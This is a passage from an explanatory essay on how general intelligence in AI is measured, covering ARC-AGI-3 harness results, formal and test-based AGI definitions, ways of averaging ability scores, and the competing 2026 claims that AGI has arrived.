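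An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why custom harnesses are excluded. Researchers at Duke University, who had seen a few of the public games, built a harness that raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers' strategy worked only in some games, so the high score mostly reflected their own intelligence.

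The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. But the headline goes too far, because a harness alone can't explain Astra's score. With the same two kinds of feature switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games.

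### Learning without the rest of what one knows

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even when they solved a game. Astra cost much more than the human testers, though. Its best run in the Standard harness cost about $475 a game, whereas the testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses.

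ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence about only one part of contextual understanding. The man on the island learns by watching the boat, but he also knows about the moon, the sea and timetables, and he knows that a fisherman is a good person to ask. A game in ARC-AGI-3 would show him a coloured square that sometimes crosses the screen. The designers removed everything that would let him use that other knowledge, because they wanted to measure learning separately from prior knowledge.

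As a result, almost everything that matters to a level is on the screen or came up earlier in the same game, so a system rarhas to work out which of its knowledge is relevant. The later levels require it to combine several rules it learned separately, so the games test a kind of contextual understanding on a very small scale. They don't test whether a system can find a useful fact among the millions it learned before the game began.

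A system can have one of these abilities without the other. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best models at noticing hidden constraints, such as that the car has to be at the car wash, but it had almost no success in a small world with new rules. A system might also master the games and still advise people to walk to the car wash, and Astra's results on the games can't rule that out.

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation made the broader claim that the reasoning of today's models depends on their knowledge. It said that models do well where training has covered the subject and their answers can be checked, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of the subject. That contrast is too sharp, because knowing a subject helps people reason about it too. For example, people find a logic puzzle about letters and numbers on cards much harder than the same puzzle about who is old enough to drink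 beer. This benefit to reasoning is a large part of why contextual understanding is worth having.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a clear step forward, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games follow fixed rules, each has a definite goal, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. On a real island, by contrast, the boat might be late, or the man might decide that the flight wasn't worth catching.

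### Whether practice bought these scores too

Critics suspect that companies have trained models specifically for ARC-AGI-3, as they may have done for the earlier tests. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. The company could have trained it on similar games and rewarded it for exploring, finding rules and recovering from mistakes, without seeing the private games. ARC Prize, however, attributes the model's gain to better logical reasoning.

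Guanghan Ning tested models on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3. Its improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

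The model stated the rules before its first move, when it had nothing to learn them from, so it must have recognised the type of game. People do this too, and it is a useful way to apply old knowledge to something new. But it relies on what Chollet calls prior knowledge, and a score that depends on prior knowledge overstates how efficiently the system learns.

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to limit this advantage. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games alone shouldn't help a model much. The protection is weaker against a company that generates thousands of new games, since some of them may use the private mechanics.

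The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out almost six months after the test. Astra used half as many actions as people, as one would expect from either a very efficient learner or a player who had seen many similar games. Chollet's formula distinguishes the two by how much relevant knowledge the system had at the start. Applying it to Astra would require knowing what games it practised on in training.

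## Scoring general intelligence as a whole

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns, and tests such as CORE-100 and NoLiMa each measure one other ability. Researchers have also tried to score general intelligence as a whole. Their proposals differ in which tasks they include, how they combine the results and whether they treat people as the right comparison, so a model can look halfway to AGI on one scale and far from it on another. None includes a separate score for contextual understanding, which affects each overall score only indirectly.

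### Reward in every computable environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, another AI researcher, proposed the broadest measure, which they called universal intelligence. Put in words, it is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, as a game does. The score of an agent π is

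Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so it measures how complicated the environment is. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and nothing in the others scores 0.113. An agent that earns 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1 in the other two scores 0.095, although most people would call it more general.

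Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method exists for finding K. To see why no such method exists, suppose a program a million bits long could calculate K for any text. A second program, only slightly longer, could use it to search all possible texts and print the first one whose shortest program is over a billion bits long. But the second program prints that text and is only about a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

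Researchers can still approximate the score. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness compared a few simple learning agents, using short random programs as environments. The result depends partly on the programming language, because an environment that takes 20 bits to describe in one language may take 60 in another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their definition was not yet a usable test, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out.

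Contextual understanding probably has little effect on an agent's universal intelligence score. An environment with a car, a garage, a neighbour and an airport takes an enormous program to specify, so it has practically no weight in the score. The agent also starts each environment afresh, so nothing it learned in one can help it in the next. An agent with the right answers built in scores the same as one that learns them, whereas Chollet's measure lowers the score for prior knowledge.

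### Performance and generality as separate scales

Legg later worked on a more practical proposal, Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It rates a system's performance and generality separately. The table shows the resulting grid, with some of the paper's 2023 examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
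| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | people doing online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
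| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

In this scheme, a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To reach a level, it has to perform at that level on most of those tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI", Level 2 in the right-hand column, was closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

The grid shows that Stockfish and the ChatGPT of 2023 were impressive in different ways. But Morris and colleagues did not fix a list of tasks or say how many of them count as "most", so two people could place the same model on different levels. The grid also doesn't measure whether a system's abilities are connected. A thousand separate competent programs, with another to choose between them, might qualify as general, although Simon would reject such a collection.

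### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It scores AI systems on a list of tasks based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition.

Psychologists arrived at this theory by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. If people who remember lists of digits well also tend to remember lists of words well, both tests probably depend on the same ability. More than a century of such work led to a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow this hierarchy.

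Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for AI and gave each of them 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | fit three cities into a 14-day trip | 0 | 7 |
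| Working memory | add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

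GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to learn its context again in every interaction. They regard long context windows and retrieval from an outside store as workarounds. They argue that a long context window takes a lot of computation and fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Their view is close to Patel's and far from Amodei's.

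Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 stands for someone who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a college degree. Their examples include naming the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council, which many educated people couldn't do. They report no test of well-educated adults, so a total of 57 can't be read as a little over half of what such an adult would score.

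Giving the ten broad abilities equal weight also leads to odd weights for the narrower skills within them. Using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds is worth one point, the same as planning. Calculus is worth two points, and so is all of common sense. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one reasonable choice among many.

Another difficulty is that the theory is based on people. A person who does well on one broad ability tends to do well on the others, so a total is a fair summary of most people's abilities. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a person, and its total doesn't show this. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

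The direct questions in the general knowledge section hardly test contextual understanding. Both models got full marks for common sense, but a model can correctly answer what happens to a falling bottle and still advise someone to walk to the car wash. An examiner could use pairs of questions like those in CORE-100 instead. Personalization adherence, a task under memory storage, probably comes closest to testing contextual understanding. It requires a system to learn a user's preferences or corrections and apply them later without a reminder. Some of the reasoning tasks also require contextual understanding, since working out what another person knows takes general knowledge as well as logic.

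In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, and some of the gaps have probably narrowed. For example, one point is for adaptation, which an examiner can measure with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra would probably do better, because it worked out unstated rules from feedback in ARC-AGI-3.

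It is less clear whether a 2026 model would still score zero on memory storage. An assistant that saves notes could often recall the topic of yesterday's conversation. The examiner would have to decide whether notes count as memory, and that decision alone could change the total score by several points.

### How to combine ten scores

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores because an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A model could get 90 out of 100 with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example as a warning about their own total score.

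There are other ways to average. Fourati uses a family of them, in which a single number p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

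Take a system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth:

- Arithmetic mean: (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82
- Geometric mean: (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 72
- Harmonic mean: 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50

A system that scores 82 on all ten abilities gets 82 by every method. The uneven system has the same arithmetic mean, but its harmonic mean is 32 points lower.

Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. His coherence score is the average of Mₚ over all values from −1 to 1, and he applied it to the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues had scored. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58, not 57.)

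| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities at 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Nine at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | about 70 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

So GPT-5's score drops from over half to under a quarter, mainly because of its zero in memory storage. Fourati calculated that if that zero became 30 and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61, and the coherence score would more than double, to about 55.

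Such a large jump from one ability is partly an artefact of how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The 16 in the table corresponds to a replacement of one millionth of full marks. With one hundredth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 and its coherence score about 36. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so the coherence score of any model with a zero depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

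Fourati argues that his score also agrees better with difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 18% its Pro version got on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. But two matches between unrelated scales are weak evidence. Claude Opus 5 later solved most of ARC-AGI-2, but a zero in memory storage would still keep its coherence score low.

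The right average depends on whether one ability can make up for the lack of another. The man whose car is at the garage has to find the relevant facts, combine them, remember the message and deal with an unfamiliar situation. If he has a 90% chance of managing each of the first three and a 10% chance of managing the last, and the chances are independent, he catches his flight only about 7% of the time (0.9³ × 0.1). The arithmetic mean of the four chances is 70%, which greatly overstates his chance of catching it.

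But abilities sometimes substitute for each other. A chain of thought lets a model combine facts that it can't combine without one, and notes can replace part of a missing memory. An average that never allowed for this would also be misleading. Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean overrates systems with uneven abilities, but only tests of complete tasks can show how much a particular weakness hurts performance.

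### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Legg and Morris, don't propose a total. Their framework of March 2026 compares a system with people on ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which is producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking
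- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

Examiners first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and varied in format and difficulty, and an independent party should be able to check them. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. For each faculty, the examiners work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. Hendrycks and colleagues make no such comparison, and Burnell and colleagues list its absence among the shortcomings of earlier work.

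The result is a profile of ten percentages. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks, while one above it on all ten should do well in many situations. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that second standard (0.5¹⁰). They are related, so the real share is larger, but it must still be well below half. A system could therefore fail the standard and still have a more even profile than most people.

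The framework covers more of contextual understanding than the other proposals do. Its attention category includes focusing on information relevant to the current goal, and its memory category includes dropping outdated information. Memory also includes prospective memory, which is remembering a plan at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. The man who has to remember the garage when he reaches for his keys needs something very similar. Common-sense knowledge has its own entry, and problem solving is meant to show whether a system can use its faculties together.

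Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because users get the whole system and companies often don't disclose how it works inside. They admit that if a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. A better harness would also make the same model count as more intelligent, which they compare to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter.

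The paper profiles invented systems because many of the tests needed to profile real ones did not exist in March. Burnell and colleagues therefore joined with Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to announce a contest with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had a month to design tests for the five faculties where existing tests left the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

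In the post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, one of the winners, describes an entry on executive functions. In its farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them. Partway through, the goal changes. A Claude Haiku model had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

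In another game, the player must discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn but kept testing the others until about turn 13. By then the game had reversed the rules, and the model didn't explore again. At some point, both models had the information they needed but failed to act on it, much as other models did with the car wash.

Five people tried the games and found them trivial, but the framework requires a large sample. zxsimon doesn't claim that success in the games predicts success in real work, and also asks whether the models performed as well as they could, since the wording of a prompt can affect their performance.

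### Economically valuable work

Some definitions avoid mental abilities and refer to jobs instead. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, had proposed something similar in 2005, that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also define AGI by most economically valuable work, but they only require a system to match people. (Language models drafted most of that report, which RAND published, and researchers then checked and revised it.)

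A definition of this kind is useful to anyone planning for unemployment or deciding what to invest in, but its exact wording matters a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

Measuring progress towards such a goal is difficult. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn. The goal also changes, because work loses much of its economic value once machines do it cheaply. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks.

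One current measurement uses GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI based on the work of professionals in dozens of occupations. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported in April that GPT-5.5 led its version of the test with an Elo rating of 1785. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

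A model rated 100 points below GPT-5.5 should therefore lose about 64% of comparisons with it. The rating only ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them outperforms the people who do this work. GDPval consists of single tasks with a clear brief, while a job also includes noticing that a task needs doing, remembering what the client disliked last time and dropping a plan when circumstances change.

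The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, comes closer to measuring how well AI agents do whole projects. It gives them freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, in fields from architecture to video animation. At its release, the best agent did only 2.5% of the projects well enough for a reasonable client to accept. Much stronger models have come out since, so the figure is only a starting point for judging agents in 2026. But GPT-5 was already available then, so a model could evidently earn more than half the points on a list of mental abilities when even the best agent failed at nearly all of these projects.

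Money alone is a poor measure of generality. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as a system that can make $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A profit test would also miss the three-year-old in Simon's example, who earns nothing but understands a pile of blocks in the way Simon wants an AGI to.

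### Whether people are general at all

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think all these definitions start from a mistake. Most of the definitions take people as the model of general intelligence, but people are specialists. Evolution made them good at what survival required, such as walking, planning and recognising things by sight. People underestimate these abilities because they feel easy, and hardly notice the tasks they can't do at all.

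Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player in history, looks brilliant only compared with other people. An ordinary computer can beat him, so by any non-human standard he is bad at chess. If even the most talented and devoted human can't become good at chess, they argue, people can't adapt to everything.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain, like a general-purpose computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, which doesn't mean that people do well in every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

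They are right about that, but it does little to weaken a score such as the one in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues chose people as the standard because they are "the only existing example of general intelligence". Someone who prefers to call human ability "broad", or who, like Chollet, calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, can still ask whether a machine matches it. But the lack of another example doesn't justify treating human ability as the upper limit, and Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably complain that matching people would be a narrow goal for a whole field.

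They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This argument is weaker, because the theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, and the vast majority of them have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments, and the real world also has many regularities, so one method can be better than another across a very wide range of problems.

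Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and could also do useful things people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They present this as easier to assess than a list of everything a system can do, but Chollet's work on the same idea shows how hard it is to separate quick learning from earlier practice. Somebody also has to decide which tasks are important, which is much the same problem as deciding which work is economically valuable.

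Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, since a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on fewer tasks. Specialising works well in chess, but, as Dreyfus argued, everyday life has no fixed list of facts that could matter. A system that specialised in planning menus would still have to know that one of tonight's dinner guests mentioned a peanut allergy during a conversation about air travel.

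## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

No measure of general intelligence is widely enough accepted to settle whether a particular model is an AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which has a journal and a conference on AGI, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

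### How much Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim was weaker than it sounds. Hu Zhe's column *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that when a journalist asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the word no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or even spiritual concept. AGI's arrival would once have triggered certain terms of that agreement, but the companies have since replaced the trigger with a fixed period. Brockman also left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

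Huang didn't hedge, but *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had made the same announcement in March. In March, according to TechSpot, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI had already arrived by then, Astra can't have brought it. Huang's September post also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's units, so he was partly advertising. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

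### Which tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The table lists six of them, with results from the society, OpenAI and Marcus.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | pass for a person in typed conversation | only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | produce something its designers can't explain from its design | only from earlier GPT models |
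| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Nilsson's employment test | do the jobs people get paid for | indirect: 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on business workflows |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | at least eight of ten difficult tasks | one or two, by Marcus's estimate |
| Wozniak's coffee test | make coffee in a stranger's home | none, since it would take a robot |

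So the clearest pass is ARC-AGI-3, and only in the harness that preserves Astra's reasoning.

Astra would probably pass Turing's test too. In March 2025, researchers in San Diego found that people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the actual humans. The Lovelace Test was designed for programs whose designers understood them, so an output they couldn't explain would suggest originality. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces its outputs, even the poor ones, so the test may now be far too easy.

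Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up their ten tasks for a bet at the end of 2024. The tasks range from following the plot of an unseen film to writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Following the film is a good test of contextual understanding, because viewers have to interpret each scene using earlier ones and what they know about people. But hardly any human could manage the screenplay or the discovery. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. That seems right, especially as Marcus also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which asks only for the abilities of a well-educated adult. His figure of one or two is also his own estimate, not a judge's ruling.

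The society raises a less obvious problem about which system deserves the credit. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show what Astra can do without the other model.

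Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra got the same overall score from the testing company Artificial Analysis as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse than Sol on some tests, including customer support and reasoning over long documents. The long-document result matters most here because those tests measure whether a model can interpret one passage in the light of many others.

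OpenAI also changed its own figure for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score around the launch, from 98.6% in a draft for news organisations to 99.9% on the published page. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspect "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. The two numbers match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high reasoning effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better setting. That makes almost no difference here, but the same practice could change the ranking of models whose scores are close.

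### The case that earlier models already qualified

Some academics had declared AGI months before Astra, and they did define it. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the language models of the time were generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

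They judge machines by the standard we apply to people. We infer people's intelligence from accumulated evidence of what they say and do, without examining how their minds work. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels, which is more than we require of people before calling them intelligent.

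They answer most objections by finding a person, or an imaginary being, with the same shortcoming:

- Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories and assert them confidently too.
- Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking's physical limits didn't reduce his intelligence.
- Models don't act until someone asks, but an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.
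- Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year.

The comparison with people is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection. More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's poll also chose to walk to the car wash, so that mistake alone can't disqualify a machine. The comparison is a weaker defence when the models of February lacked abilities that nearly all people have. A month later, the best of them scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, whose games untrained people could learn. Working out how an unfamiliar thing behaves is surely a common cognitive task. Astra has largely removed this objection, so the conclusion of Chen and colleagues is easier to defend now than when they published it.

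The chess answer is the weakest. A slow learner can end up just as skilled at chess, but general intelligence also includes dealing with things one hasn't learned yet. By Chollet's measure, which rates learning itself, the master who took one year is more intelligent.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still. Like Morris and colleagues, he separates generality from level of ability, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general even though they were barely articulate. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasons that a model that learns to predict text also picks up knowledge of the world, and that people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. This definition requires some contextual understanding, but so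 little that GPT-3, released in 2020, might meet it.

### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, extend a short reply they published in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including new ones, and that later writers weakened it to high scores on tests or economic usefulness. But in 1997 Gubrud already defined AGI partly by its usefulness in industrial and military jobs. Still, their definition is close to what most of the field's founders wanted, and meeting it requires much of what contextual understanding involves.

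Their second argument is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort new photographs, but nobody concludes that they could reason about people. Similarly, language models and human evaluators often agreed on how reliable news sources were but used different criteria. When evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident answer.

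That difference is real, but tests on uncertain cases revealed it in the models' behaviour. It is therefore a reason to run better tests rather than to reject behaviour as a kind of evidence.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that behaviour can't be enough to establish intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, he imagines a table that lists a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. The table would pass any typed test without having any intelligence. He says we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they are built like us, and that it isn't prejudice to take into account that a computer is built differently.

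His example refutes the claim that intelligence is just behaviour. Whether it applies to language models depends on how they work, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answer by replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model, and a table of ready-made replies has no such intermediate step to change.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci has a different objection to the comparison with people. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM* and a letter to *Nature* in April, he argues that Chen and colleagues treat both brains and language models as black boxes, although only the brain is one, because people built the models. But people can build something without fully understanding it. Developers know the training procedure and every weight, yet Anthropic's researchers needed a new tool and many experiments to find the J-space in their own model. Leon Bergen, one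 of the people Vannacci criticizes, says we don't understand why these systems succeeded.

Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, notices that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Transferring knowledge is part of contextual understanding, but the other two requirements concern autonomy, which a system could lack even if it understood everything put to it.

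### Five sceptics and their separate objections

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, and doubts that Astra matches them. He told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He says ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a system adapts to new problems, and that no single test could cover everything "general" implies. His standard includes contextual understanding, since eight-year-olds have plenty of it. It is also very strict, because a system that lacks even one ability fails.

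Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He means this as a criticism, because he finds it lacks a creative spark. But a system that could do whatever a leading AI researcher can do, and faster, would meet many definitions of AGI.

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", says Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a Scientific American article from the time of GPT-4. Different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children's changeable minds help them learn fast and make new connections easily, but also make them bad at planning.

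If Gopnik is right, nothing will ever be an AGI in the strict sense. But we can still assess contextual understanding without using that term, by asking how well a child, an adult or a model uses what it knows, and we can expect each to be better at some parts of this than others. The trade-off Gopnik describes has a counterpart in language models, where training that helps a model absorb new facts quickly can also make it forget old ones.

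Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks definitions of AGI have narrowed. Early AI researchers wanted machines that could deal with the physical world as well as talk. According to Mitchell, when robots continued to struggle with objects, AGI came to mean only cognitive tasks, and then only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In her 2021 essay "Why AI is Harder Than We Think", she argues that it may not be possible to separate cognitive abilities from physical ones. Human intelligence seems to be one closely connected system, in which common sense depends on having a body, emotions and a life among other people.

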